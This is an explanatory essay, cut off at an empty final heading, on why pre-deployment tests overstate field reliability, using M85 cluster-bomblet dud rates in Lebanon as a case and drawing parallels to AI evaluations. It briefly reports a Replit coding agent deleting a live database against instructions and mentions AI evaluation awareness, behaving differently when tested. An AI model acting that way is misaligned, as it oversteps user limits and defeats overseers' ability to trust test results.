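# Why reliability measured before deployment overstates reliability in the field

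## What does a reliability figure measure, and why compare AI with cluster munitions?

Reliability is the share of uses in which a product does what its makers intended. Engineers usually estimate it by testing a sample before the product enters service. Buyers and regulators then rely on the estimate, as do military officers who must judge what a strike will leave behind. Many products fail more often in the field, meaning in real use, than their tests predicted. The difference between the two failure rates is the test-to-field gap.

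Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also test their systems before release, but it is hard to establish whether those tests predict behaviour in use, because the systems and their uses keep changing. Tests are easier to compare with use for cluster munitions, an older technology. Makers and owners of the M85, a small explosive charge that artillery shells scatter by the dozen, quoted failure rates below 1%, but King, Dullum and Østern found in *M85* (2007) that the rate on the ground after the 2006 war in Lebanon was about 10%.

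### Cluster munitions and duds

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and releases many smaller explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets, over an area. One weapon may hold from ten to several hundred. Armies wanted them for targets that were spread out or whose exact position was unknown, which would otherwise have taken many ordinary warheads, according to *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2016), a handbook from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the weapon for the states that have joined it, except for a few advanced designs with fewer than ten submunitions.

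The M85 is an example of the common artillery type. A 155 mm shell carries 49 M85 bomblets in stacks. A timed fuze in the shell's nose sets off a powder charge at a height of 400 to 600 metres. The charge pushes the bomblets out through the back, and the shell's spin helps spread them. Each bomblet weighs about 290 grams and should explode when it hits the ground. If the main fuze fails, a self-destruct device is meant to explode the bomblet a little later.

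A submunition that does not explode as intended is a dud. The failure rate, or dud rate, is the number of duds divided by the number of submunitions released. Some manufacturers and governments prefer the hazardous dud rate, which counts only the duds found armed. Even a low failure rate can leave many duds because these weapons release so many submunitions. Twelve rockets from the American MLRS launcher release 7,728 submunitions, and a failure rate of 1% leaves about 77 duds, each light enough for a child to pick up. During the negotiations that led to the 2008 treaty, some participants proposed to exempt submunitions that failed less than 1% of the time, so a weapon's legality might have depended on a failure rate measured in tests.

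### Testing an AI system before release

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of an AI system before release that is meant to judge how it will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the usual kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, such as multiple-choice questions or programming problems, and the result is typically the share of tasks the system completes correctly. In red-teaming, people or automated tools act as adversaries and search for ways to make the system misbehave. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how often it would occur, and finding no failures does not prove that the risk is low. Field-testing takes place in a real working environment, so it comes closest to actual use.

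Companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations to make important decisions about releasing a model. But the same review identifies an "evaluation gap" between a model's results before deployment and its performance in the real world.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several serious failures in use by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or buying goods. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A chatbot run by New York City's government gave businesses illegal advice. These systems had been judged capable in internal assessments. The incidents show that such failures happen, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of all the times the same assistant left a database alone.

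### What the fraction leaves out

*Munitions System Reliability*, the 2005 report of a task force that Kenneth Israel chaired for a Pentagon advisory board, expresses reliability as the number of munitions that work divided by the number used. If 990 of 1,000 bomblets explode as they should, reliability is 99% and the failure rate is 1%. An AI benchmark score is the same kind of fraction, with tasks in place of bomblets.

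A reliability figure depends on what is counted as part of the system. The task force multiplies the reliabilities of the aircraft or gun, the container that dispenses the submunitions, and the submunitions themselves. If each works 99% of the time, all three work together only about 97% of the time, so a figure for the submunitions alone would overstate the reliability of the whole system.

A reliability figure also depends on what counts as a success. This is fairly clear for a bomblet, which either explodes as intended or does not. Success is harder to judge for an AI agent, which may reach the right result by an unsafe route, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, or produce work that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule.

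The meaning of a reliability figure depends most on the conditions of the test. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of teams that run AI agents in real businesses, uses essentially this definition and finds that reliability is the teams' main obstacle. Kenneth Israel's task force called the results of US munitions tests accurate "snapshots at those times and under those conditions". The military normally tested its stored ammunition in conditions ideal for it, such as on hard desert soil, but age, storage, angle of impact and terrain could all make a munition fail more often. A measured failure rate of 1% therefore applies only to the terrain, range and ammunition age used in the test.

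### One formula for a mixture of conditions

Real use mixes conditions, and so does any test. A single formula connects them:

overall failure rate = the sum, over all conditions, of (how often the condition occurs) × (failure rate in that condition)

In symbols, F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ, where each p is the share of uses that fall under one condition, each f is the failure rate under that condition, and the shares add up to 1. Reliability engineers call the list of shares an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies this scheme to groups of AI agents that work together. It divides all possible inputs into classes of similar difficulty, using features such as the type of task. It then uses a log of past use to estimate how often each class occurs, and tests to estimate how often the agents fail in each class.

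A hypothetical system fails 1% of the time in easy conditions and 15% of the time in hard ones. Its developers test it on 1,000 cases, 2% of them hard. Customers then use it on 1,000 cases, 40% of them hard. The table gives the expected number of failures.

| Condition | Failure rate | Cases in the test | Failures in the test | Cases in use | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 980 | 9.8 | 600 | 6 |
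| Hard | 15% | 20 | 3 | 400 | 60 |
| All | | 1,000 | 12.8 (about 1.3%) | 1,000 | 66 (6.6%) |

The failure rate in use is about five times the rate in the test, even though the system has not changed and nobody has cheated. Each percentage is correct for the cases used to measure it.

With only two conditions, the failure rate is 1% plus 14 percentage points times the share of hard cases, so it rises by 1.4 points when that share rises by ten. A test can also overstate the failure rate. If half its cases were hard, it would give 8%, which is worse than these customers experience. A condition that never occurs in the test has no effect on the result, however badly the system performs in it.

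Under this formula, a change of mix alone cannot raise the overall failure rate above 15%, the rate in the worse of the two conditions. If customers found the system failing 20% of the time, either it fails more often in at least one of those conditions than the developers believed, or customers use it in a third condition that the test did not include.

A published AI example comes close to this arithmetic. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recounts. The original study, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), varied the assumed share of each kind of question without changing the model. By the simple formula, a user with nine easy questions for every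 hard one would see about 13% wrong answers, and a user with the reverse proportions would see about 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, gave steadier results under the same changes, as the formula predicts for a model whose failure rates on the two sets are closer together. The proportions were illustrative and nobody had measured what real users ask, so the example shows only how much the mix could matter.

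Finding the real mix of tasks is the hard part. For a language model, it would have to cover combinations of purpose, language, expertise and type of document, among other things. Records of past use help only partly, because some important kinds of task are rare in them and user feedback may be selective. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition does not transfer directly to AI agents. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of demands to average over. This is a sound objection to using the formula to forecast an agent's failure rate precisely. It has less force against using the formula to understand a gap that has already appeared, because some mix of tasks did occur over any past month, whether or not anyone recorded it, and that month's failures depended on it.

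### Why munitions are a useful comparison

The M85 bomblet has three features that seldom occur together. Its makers and several armies gave a figure for its reliability, so there is a definite claim to check. Armies used it in large numbers, and the units were nearly identical. Most importantly, the bomblets that failed stayed where they fell.

That last feature lets outsiders measure the failure rate. A clearance survey is a systematic search of a strike site after the fighting, in which teams find, record and remove the unexploded items. If the traces on the ground also show how many shells opened there, the searchers can multiply that number by 49 to get the total number of bomblets released. They don't need the army's firing records, which Israel had not made public when King and colleagues did their work. The difference they were looking for is large. At a failure rate of 1%, shells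 with 49 bomblets each leave on average one dud for every two shells, while at 10% they leave about five duds per shell.

Careful counts like these were scarce. In 2005 Kenneth Israel's task force found that the US military had no systematic way to determine how often its munitions failed in combat, and the task force dismissed most outside estimates as unscientific. The Lebanese sites are valuable for that reason, but a handful of sites for one type of bomblet is a narrow base for conclusions about testing in general.

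The comparison has limits on the AI side too. Developers update AI systems, and the software and data around them change, so a test result may describe a version no longer in use. How users phrase a request or act on an answer can affect whether the system fails. Unlike a bomblet, an AI system may also recognise that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

Even so, we can examine four possible causes of a gap in both fields. Test conditions may be easier than conditions in actual use. The statistics may mislead because there were few trials or someone selected which results to report. The people who measure or publish the failure rate may have an incentive to keep it low. And there may be no independent verification. Such verification requires measurement by a party that has access to the data it needs, did not make the system, and does not gain from a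 particular result.

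## What did tests claim about the M85 bomblet, and what did clearance teams find?

British artillery first fired the M85 in combat in southern Iraq in 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence later told Richard Moyes, who edited the study by King and colleagues, that commanders had assumed 0.74% of the bomblets would be duds. In April 2003 Adam Ingram, a defence minister, told Parliament that the shell carrying the M85 had a "proven maximum" bomblet failure rate of 2%, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of debates.

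In June an MP asked Ingram for recent independent evidence. Ingram cited army trials from 1994 and acceptance tests, in which the buyer fires a sample of a new purchase, and said both were consistent with a 2% failure rate. The same answer in Hansard (2003) gives the official target as at least 95% reliability, so a shell could meet it with one bomblet in twenty failing.

The 0.74% figure also came from acceptance firings. In 2006 the ministry combined it with a worse result of 2.3%, from firings in the autumn of 2005, to get 1.9%. Ingram was still averaging results in April 2007. His reply, which Battle Updates reproduced, was based on every test and acceptance firing over the life of the shell. Israel Military Industries, which developed the M85, quoted a far lower figure of 0.06%, but this was a hazardous dud rate, which counts only armed duds.

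### The Norwegian trial of 2006

Norway owned the same bomblet in German-made shells. In 2004 its government had announced a 1% limit on duds for any type of munition, in any climate and on any terrain, and it believed its own stock complied. News reports then revealed that the British firings with a 2.3% dud rate had taken place in Norway with the Norwegian army's help, and that tests of Norway's own M85s had produced a dud rate of 2.04%. The defence minister ordered a new trial.

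Gun crews fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85 bomblets at a test range in the mountains at Hjerkinn. The target was a 400 by 600 metre field of sand and gravel, where acoustic and optical sensors logged the time and position of every explosion. Searchers found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. The rate was 0.92% (58 of 6,272) with the smaller of two propellant charges and 1.47% (46 of 3,136) with the larger.

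The hard, flat ground favoured the bomblet, but the trial's count of what happened there is hard to fault because the testers knew exactly how many bomblets they had fired. King and colleagues doubt that such trials predict combat performance, yet they rank this one's data collection among the most rigorous. They knew of no published M85 test with a result above 2.3%, so overall failure rates in tests ranged from about 0.7% to 2.3%. Any field figure has to be compared with that whole range, not only with its lowest number.

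### Early signs from Iraq

British guns fired 2,098 shells containing 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq, mostly around Basra. At a failure rate of 0.74%, they would have left about 760 duds. Knut Furunes, a bomb disposal expert who served with Norwegian engineers under British command, recalled normally finding two or three duds per shell and sometimes four. That works out to a failure rate of 4% to 8%, or between 4,000 and 8,000 duds in total.

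Nobody recorded the clearance work in Iraq systematically, so King and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from it. Such recollections also tend to give high failure rates, because disposal experts have no reason to visit the site of a shell whose bomblets all exploded.

### How the teams in Lebanon counted shells

Clearance organisations had reported 107 places in south Lebanon where Israel used either the M85 or a similar bomblet, with the same body but no self-destruct device, in the 2006 war. Clearance workers often called both bomblets M85, so King and colleagues told them apart by the fuze and photographed them as proof. They confirmed 19 of the places as M85 sites and 11 as sites of the other bomblet, and left the rest undetermined. They then studied in detail six of the 19 M85 sites, none of which contained other types of cluster munition.

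At four of the six sites, a team from Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, searched both the surface and the soil. The team began with a box at least 50 metres on each side around the reported position and continued until they were 50 metres past the last object they had found. They then searched to a depth of 20 centimetres with a detector. They photographed every dud and recorded its coordinates and condition.

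The teams counted the duds they found, but had to use the debris to work out how many bomblets had been released. Just before the bomblets leave the shell, its base falls off and lands among or behind them, although it may bounce and roll. The empty casing flies on and digs a crater further along the line of fire. An aluminium plate that pushes the bomblets out also tends to land ahead of them. The base also shows how many bomblets the shell carried. A base fitted with a gas generator, which extends the shell's range, comes from a shell with 49 bomblets, while a plain hollow base comes from one with 63. At the M85 sites the teams found only bases with gas generators.

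Many casings and craters remained a year after the fighting, partly because residents were afraid to enter. The surveyors also examined the holes left by exploding bomblets and the leftover ribbons, whose width differs between bomblet types. They talked to farmers and goat herders who knew the land. If this evidence did not establish the number of shells, they gave no failure rate for the site.

Three of the six sites fell into that category. For these, King and colleagues worked backwards from the duds found. A film of one site showed about 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. At a failure rate of 1%, some 40 shells would have had to hit that square, which would have left obvious traces. A second site, an olive grove, yielded 26 duds in two days, which would have required more than 50 shells at the same rate. At the third, the team found six duds and debris that suggested two shells at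 most, which would mean a failure rate of at least 6%. But accounts of what other people had already carried away conflicted, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

### Three sites with firm counts

The mine action coordination centre numbered the Lebanese sites. CBU 804 is stony ground near the village of Aytarun. The research team counted 19 duds there: seven that it found, 11 that the Lebanese army had earlier destroyed at positions the team could verify, and one that had exploded and killed a goat at a spot the landowner showed them. The team left out three more that the army reported clearing, because it could not confirm where they had been. Four shell bases lay on the site, so the researchers assumed four shells with 196 bomblets, although they thought three shells more likely. With three shells and all 22 reported duds, the dud rate would be 15%.

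The site CBU 805 consists of olive groves and cactus around a house. The team found six duds there, and the army had removed another 11 after the researchers inspected them. Three shells had opened normally and released 147 bomblets, so the 17 duds give a rate of 11.6%. A fourth shell lay unopened 1.5 metres underground. One of the duds might have come out of it when it hit the ground, and without that dud the rate is 10.9%.

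In the steep valley at CBU 601 Alpha, one shell left a distinct pattern on the rocks about 150 metres from the other strikes. Six of the shell's 49 bomblets were duds.

The table's last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each count, roughly the range of underlying failure rates that could plausibly have produced that count. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small numbers of failures.

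| Where | Duds | Bomblets | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at least 19 | 196 | 9.7% | 6.3% to 14.6% |
| CBU 805 | 17 | 147 | 11.6% | 7.3% to 17.7% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 6 | 49 | 12.2% | 5.7% to 24.2% |
| Three sites together | 42 | 392 | 10.7% | 8.0% to 14.2% |
| Norwegian trial, 2006 | 104 | 9,408 | 1.11% | 0.9% to 1.3% |

(King and colleagues print 9.6% and 11.5% for the first two sites because they cut the decimals off instead of rounding.)

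Even the smallest site, with one shell, has an interval that starts well above the highest test result.

These intervals are somewhat too narrow. The formula treats each bomblet as a separate trial, but the 392 bomblets came from only eight shells, and bomblets from one shell tend to succeed or fail together because they share the same spin, opening height and ground. CBU 804 and CBU 805 are also only about 250 metres apart, by the coordinates King and colleagues list, so the same guns may have hit both on the same day. If the 392 bomblets gave only as much information as 98 independent ones, the interval for the three sites together would widen to about 6% to 18%, still far above 1%.

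### Shells that opened wrongly

Three more shells fell at CBU 601 Alpha, and King and colleagues left their bomblets out of the failure rate. These shells either hit the ground unopened and scattered their load or opened far too low. One released its bomblets at a height of about 10 metres, all within a circle 3 metres wide. Of the three shells' 147 bomblets, 43 (29%) failed to explode. Including them brings the site's total to 49 duds out of 196 bomblets, or 25%, and raises the rate for all three sites together from 10.7% to about 16%.

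The researchers excluded bomblets from shells that opened too late because they wanted to measure the reliability of the bomblet itself. A shell may open too late because its own fuze is faulty or because the gun crew set it wrongly, and neither depends on the quality of the M85. The exclusion also makes the comparison with the tests fairer, since the makers' claims concerned bomblets that a shell had released properly.

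A failure rate for bomblets alone is the wrong measure of risk for people living nearby. A farmer faces all 49 duds at CBU 601 Alpha, whatever caused them. In the terms Kenneth Israel's task force used, the farmer's risk depends on the reliability of the whole system, including the shell. At the three sites, four of the twelve shells failed to open properly. Twelve shells are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the failures suggest that a rate for bomblets alone can leave out a large share of the duds.

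### How far the 10% can be trusted

The choice of sites is the most serious weakness. The coordination centre learned of strikes from the duds they left behind, so, as King and colleagues acknowledge, a shell whose bomblets all exploded would never have entered the sample. If the true failure rate were 1.11% and bomblets failed independently, 58% of shells would leave no duds. Looking only at the other 42% would raise the apparent rate to only about 2.6%, because most of those shells would have just one dud.

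Failures may not have been independent, however. Most M85 shells may have worked very well and a few very badly, perhaps because of a poor batch, and the survey may have found the bad ones. But the split would have to be extreme. For 42 duds to be 1.11% of the total, the Norwegian result, Israeli guns would have had to fire about 77 shells, containing about 3,780 bomblets. The survey counted eight shells, so about 69 more would have had to land without leaving a single dud. For 2.3%, the worst test result, the number of dud-free shells would be about 29. The sites with no firm shell count make this explanation harder to believe, since the teams recorded at least 52 more duds there.

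The same calculation applies if the teams undercounted the shells, since someone might have taken the casings for scrap. If the teams had missed half the shells, the dud rate would still be above 5%, and they would have had to miss nine out of every ten for it to fall to 1.11%. Errors in the number of duds probably made the measured rate too low, because villagers and soldiers had removed some duds without leaving a record.

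The Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, estimated a lower failure rate for the M85s at Kfar Seer, between 1.5% and 3%. It based this on a brief disposal visit and recommended a full search, which it said would "undoubtedly" turn up more duds. At the two sites near Aytarun, 13 of the 36 duds, over a third, turned up only in the full search. If the visit to Kfar Seer missed a similar share, the rate there was between about 2% and 5%. Failure rates therefore probably varied a good deal between M85 strikes, and 10% may lie towards the upper end.

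Israel's records of how many M85 shells it fired would largely settle how often the bomblets failed in south Lebanon. Clearance teams there had removed about 1,500 M85s among 137,000 unexploded bomblets by the spring of 2008, according to The Herald's *The great British bomb scandal*, though the 1,500 may include some of the twin bomblets that clearance workers also called M85. At a failure rate of 10.7%, those duds would have come from fewer than 300 shells, and at 1.11%, from nearly 2,800.

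Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study and supplied the search team, also campaigned against cluster munitions, and this matters when judging the findings. In September 2025 it reissued the study by King and colleagues with the text unchanged, because Lithuania had withdrawn from the 2008 Convention and other European states were considering withdrawal. In an accompanying notice, it urged governments to stay in the Convention and rejected the idea that any submunition could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat.

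The other authors were Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and Ove Dullum, who was chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the state laboratory that advises Norway's armed forces. The laboratory had little reason to invent faults in its own army's ammunition. But it was not neutral, because Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study and Norway was by then arguing against any exemption for bomblets like the M85.

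The study guards against bias mainly by publishing the site numbers, the coordinates, the reasoning behind each count, and the choices that lowered its result. UN and Lebanese officials made random quality checks at clearance sites. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine action programme in south Lebanon, declined to endorse a particular figure but was sure the failure rate was well above the advertised 1%.

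About 10% of M85 bomblets failed at three sites. This evidence rules out a failure rate near 1% at those sites and makes one very unlikely for the M85 in Lebanon as a whole. It does not establish a general failure rate of 10%. The average for the whole war could have been 5% or 10%, and King and colleagues state that they did not set out to estimate it.

### How governments responded

Switzerland, which made the M85 under licence, said that technical changes made its version different from the one used in Lebanon. King and colleagues replied that such small changes would not affect most causes of failure. Israel Military Industries and other Israeli sources had not answered the researchers' questions about the twin bomblet.

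When the study appeared, people in Britain were already arguing about the government's wish for the treaty to exempt munitions with self-destruct devices. Critics introduced a motion in the UK Parliament (2007) that cited the finding from Lebanon, but they slightly misstated it, giving nearly 10% as the failure rate of the self-destruct device rather than of the whole bomblet.

DefenceTalk's *Use of Cluster Bombs* (2008) shows that at the start of May 2008 the Ministry of Defence still intended to keep its M85s, citing their self-deactivation mechanism. On 28 May, during the final treaty talks in Dublin, the prime minister announced that Britain was withdrawing all its cluster munitions. Cooke confirmed to a parliamentary committee that this included the M85, which the new Convention prohibited (*Minutes of Evidence*, 2008). The reversal is weak evidence about the failure rate, because a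 government may give up a weapon to secure a treaty without accepting its critics' measurements.

### Older munitions and the Gulf War

Two years before the M85 study, the task force under Kenneth Israel had described the available data on munition failures in combat as "inconsistent, largely anecdotal, and often from questionable sources". It explained that a few duds in a town can look like a reliability problem even if the failure rate is low, while many duds in empty country may go unnoticed. It recommended that the US military keep a database of the type, number and location of the munitions it fires.

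That criticism only partly applies to the Lebanese survey. King and colleagues had physical evidence for the number of bomblets released, which most earlier estimates lacked, but they had no random sample or firing records. The task force also conceded that duds were a real problem in the field.

Most of what was known about older munitions came from the 1991 Gulf War. *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the US Army had kept no data on duds in that war, so the auditors had to rely on acceptance tests. In these tests, 2% to 3.3% of the bomblets from artillery shells failed. The failure rate for the M77, a bomblet carried by rockets, ranged from 2% to 23% depending on the production lot, and the worst results came from rockets chilled to about −32°C.

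GAO returned to the subject in *Military Operations* (2002), which collected evidence of field failures from military documents. The Pentagon had previously reported failure rates of 2% to 4% for submunitions. An army study estimated 8% overall. A bomb disposal commander put the rate for some army submunitions at 15% to 20% or more in one division's area, and disposal staff estimated 40% for air force submunitions in another area, where many had landed in soft sand. These were experts' estimates for particular places, made without a count of what had been fired, a weakness the task force later complained of.

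The auditors also had both test and field figures for one type of weapon, scatterable land mines designed to destroy themselves after a set time. US forces had used about 118,000 of them. The Pentagon put the self-destruct failure rate at 0.01%, and tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years had left none live. At that rate, about 12 duds should have remained on the battlefield, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of Kuwait reported 1,977.

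The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable, pointing out that the contractor had listed 746 duds of one type of mine when US forces had fired only 432 mines of that type. GAO kept the figures in its report. It replied that the department had supplied no alternative data, and that the department's own manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and found its records thorough and accurate.

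The objection is fair, but excluding all 746 disputed mines still leaves 1,231 duds. That is about 1% of all the mines used, a hundred times the official rate, and it covers only one part of the battlefield. The army was also much less confident than the Pentagon's programme office. It warned in a 1998 field manual that 2% to 5% of such mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

The table compares claimed rates with those reported after use. Its first row is King and colleagues' summary of several wars, including those in Southeast Asia, Kuwait and Kosovo.

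| Munition | Claimed or found in tests | Reported after use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older bomblets without self-destruct devices | 2% to 6% | 10% to 30%, sometimes more | King and colleagues |
| US submunitions, Gulf War | 2% to 4% | 8% overall, 15% to 40% in some areas | GAO |
| M77 rocket bomblets, Gulf War | 2% to 23% | 10% to 20% | GAO (tests), GAO (use) |
| US self-destructing mines, Gulf War | 0.01% | at least 1% | GAO |

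The M77 row stands out because tests had already indicated the failures later seen in the field. The same was true of some artillery bomblets. Human Rights Watch reported in 2008 that the M42 and M46, the standard American types, had failed between 3% and 14% of the time under test conditions, so officials who quoted 2% to 4% were using the low end of their own side's test results. In 2003 Ingram told Parliament that the figure for the BL755, a British air-dropped cluster bomb, had risen from 5% to 6% only because the ministry had changed how it compiled the statistics. Low figures for old stock have continued to appear, such as the 2.35% that the US government quoted in 2023 for shells it was sending to Ukraine.

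King and colleagues accept that the M85 failed significantly less often than the older American bomblets, which made up most of those Israel fired in 2006. The coordination centre in south Lebanon thought 25% a realistic failure rate for all the bomblets Israel fired that year, though its estimate of the total fired came from Israeli press reports. King and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference was due to the M85's self-destruct device, because the M85 also differed in design, age, storage and quality of manufacture.

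The tests correctly showed that the M85 was more reliable than its predecessors, but they greatly overstated how reliable it was. At the three firm sites it failed about ten times as often as in the Norwegian trial, a larger gap than for the older types, which failed roughly five times as often in the field as their owners had claimed.

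## Which test conditions made the bomblets look more reliable?

Norwegian gunners in 2006 and Israeli gunners in Lebanon fired the same type of bomblet from very similar shells. About 1% failed on the Norwegian range and about 10% at the three Lebanese sites with firm counts. Some of that gap may come from differences between production batches, which the researchers could not check. The other possible causes are how the crews fired the bomblets, how old they were, and what they landed on.

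### Conditions on the range

In *M85 study revisited*, a 2025 presentation, Østern, who co-wrote the study, lists the conditions that favoured the bomblets in Norway: good ammunition, careful firing, fair weather, hard and level ground, and no vegetation. She concludes that a test gives the lowest failure rate a munition can achieve. That is slightly too strong, since the British firings in Norway a year earlier had a failure rate of 2.3%, but every condition she lists lowers the failure rate.

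The ground matters because the M85's main fuze needs a sharp blow. Dullum (2008) explains in *Cluster weapons* that such fuzes work well on firm, flat, bare ground, while grass, mud, sand and snow soften the impact. Some bomblets of the same general family have failed more than half the time in snow. Kenneth Israel's task force also reported failure rates of up to 10% for American stocks, and considerably higher rates on sand or snow.

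The Norwegian results exclude bad weather because the organisers could count duds accurately only in calm conditions. They stopped firing for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots because its noise interfered with the microphones that recorded the explosions, not because they were worried about its effect on the bomblets.

The strain of combat on crews probably explains little of the gap in Lebanon. Crews in combat are often tired, hurried and frightened in a way that crews on a range are not, but King and colleagues describe the Israeli gunners as under fairly low stress, because they fired from their own territory and nobody was firing back at them. Besides, a typical crew error, such as setting the shell's timer wrongly, makes the whole shell open in the wrong place, and the researchers had already left such shells out of their failure rate.

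The effect of age is harder to judge. The Norwegian bomblets were eight or nine years old, while all those the researchers saw in Lebanon dated from 1990, so they were about 16 years old when Israel fired them. King and colleagues doubt that a few years made much difference to well-kept ammunition, but they note that the slow-burning material in the self-destruct device ages faster than the other parts.

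According to the *Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007) by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the American fuze specialist Lee Springer said at the meeting, held in Montreux in April 2007, that no test can adequately substitute for actual ageing. The effect of those extra years is therefore unknown and may not be small.

### Two firing charges and one average

A gun crew chooses how much propellant to load. A larger charge sends the shell farther and also makes it spin faster, which puts more stress on the bomblets as they leave the shell. Some are too damaged to arm, the step in flight that makes a bomblet ready to explode. This explanation fits the Norwegian failure rates of 0.92% with the smaller charge and 1.47% with the larger. If bomblets fail independently, chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in fifty.

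Norway publicised the average, 1.11%. Two-thirds of the shells had the smaller charge, so the better result counted twice as much as the worse one. With the proportions reversed, the same bomblets would have averaged 1.29%. The average also doesn't show that the bomblets met Norway's 1% limit with the smaller charge but missed it with the larger one.

The trial also did not test the largest charge used elsewhere. The Norwegian guns could take at most five units of propellant, while the longer-barrelled guns that Israel, Britain and some other countries own can take six. King and colleagues do not know which charges Israel used in 2006, but they say crews commonly fire this long-range type of shell only with high charges.

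If the failure rate kept rising with the shell's speed as it did between the two tested charges, it would reach about 2% at six units. The rise could be steeper, since two data points don't determine the shape of a curve. But on this evidence, the firing charge can account for only a small part of a 10% failure rate.

### A backup that hardly came into play

The self-destruct device was the main reason for expecting the M85 to leave few duds. The M85's supporters also relied on it to answer the objection about soft ground, since it was meant to destroy bomblets whose main fuze had failed. The Norwegian trial involved thousands of bomblets but tested this backup only 35 times.

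The sensors on the range could distinguish explosions on impact from those the backup caused, and searchers checked whether each dud was armed. Together, the sensor data and the searches show what happened to every bomblet.

| Outcome in the Norwegian trial | Bomblets |
|---|---|
| Exploded without needing the backup | 9,278 |
| Armed, main fuze failed, backup worked | 26 |
| Armed, main fuze failed, backup failed | 9 |
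| Never armed, so neither fuze could work | 95 |
| Total | 9,408 |

On hard gravel, the main fuze failed in only 35 of the 9,313 bomblets that armed (0.4%). The backup worked in 26 of those 35 (74%). With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for that success rate runs from 58% to 86%, so the backup might fail anywhere from 14% to 42% of the time.

Other tests do little to narrow this range. Earlier Norwegian trials had put the success rate of the backup self-destruct device at 70% to 80%. At the Montreux meeting, Philipp Marti described about 20 years of Swiss army tests with more than 70,000 bomblets. The ICRC records that the device exploded only about half of the armed bomblets that would otherwise have remained on the ground. That figure covers more than one type of ammunition, and Switzerland had changed the burning components in its version, so it may not apply exactly to the bomblets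 in Lebanon. Although the backup failed about half the time, fewer than 2% of the Swiss bomblets ended up as duds, which is possible if the main fuze seldom fails.

In the Norwegian trial, too, it would have been hard to tell from the overall failure rate alone whether the bomblets had a working self-destruct device. Without this backup, 26 more would have remained as duds, and the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

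Even a 1.38% failure rate is low for ammunition that explodes on contact. Dullum cites five decades of Norwegian firing records, covering several hundred thousand shots with many kinds of ammunition, in which about 5% of ordinary artillery and mortar rounds failed. Most of these rounds had more expensive fuzes than a typical bomblet. The M85 was well made, which may explain part of the difference, but the trial conditions also seem to have been unusually favorable.

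### What the backup shares with the main fuze

A backup helps most when it fails for different reasons from the main mechanism. If each fails 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time, but only if their failures are independent.

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables both a system and its backup. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in their teaching slides on reliability, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that such faults can cancel the benefit of having a backup. The nuclear industry has led the study of these faults since the 1970s because its safety depends on several protective systems not failing at once.

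The M85 has two common causes of this kind. Neither fuze can work until the bomblet has armed, and King and colleagues count at least 20 ways arming can go wrong. Both fuzes also set off the same detonator, the small charge that explodes the main one, so if the detonator is faulty, neither fuze can explode the bomblet.

The Norwegian results show how much the first of these matters. Without the backup there would have been 130 duds, but 95 of them had never armed, so the backup could not act on them. It worked in 74% of the remaining cases, which removed only a fifth of the 130 duds. If it had been able to act on all of them and had worked at the same rate, about 33 would have been left, a failure rate of 0.36%.

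Backup designers can avoid some of this. Springer described an American self-destruct mechanism that was completely independent of the main fuze and would destroy the fuze of a bomblet that had not armed. He said bomblets with this mechanism had worked more than 99% of the time. But that figure also came from testing, and the better design cost more.

### How a 1% test result can become 10%

The failure rate of a bomblet like the M85 depends on three quantities:

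failure rate = share that never arm + (share that arm × main fuze's failure rate × backup's failure rate)

The following calculation is an illustration, because nobody has measured how often the M85's main fuze fails on different kinds of ground. It keeps the share of bomblets that never arm at 1.0%, as on the Norwegian range, and varies the main fuze's failure rate and the backup's success rate. The columns use the backup's measured success rate and the two ends of its interval.

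| Main fuze fails in | Backup works 86% of the time | Backup works 74% of the time | Backup works 58% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of armed bomblets (the range) | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 20% of armed bomblets | 3.8% | 6.1% | 9.3% |
| 35% of armed bomblets | 5.9% | 10.0% | 15.6% |

On the range, the quality of the backup fuze makes almost no difference to the failure rate. Where the main fuze often fails, uncertainty about the backup changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of more than two. The trial was large enough to measure the failure rate on hard gravel precisely, but its results would not have been enough to usefully predict the rate in mud, even if someone had known exactly how often the main fuze would fail there.

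The calculation also assumes that the backup works equally well everywhere, which may be wrong in either direction. On hard ground, a main fuze that fails after a good impact probably has a bad detonator, which the backup cannot fix. On soft ground, more of the failures would be sound bomblets that hit too weakly, so the backup might rescue more than 74% of them. Old burning material in the backup would lower that share. King and colleagues found duds in Lebanon whose backup had started to burn but had not exploded the bomblet.

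### Why soft ground is not the whole explanation

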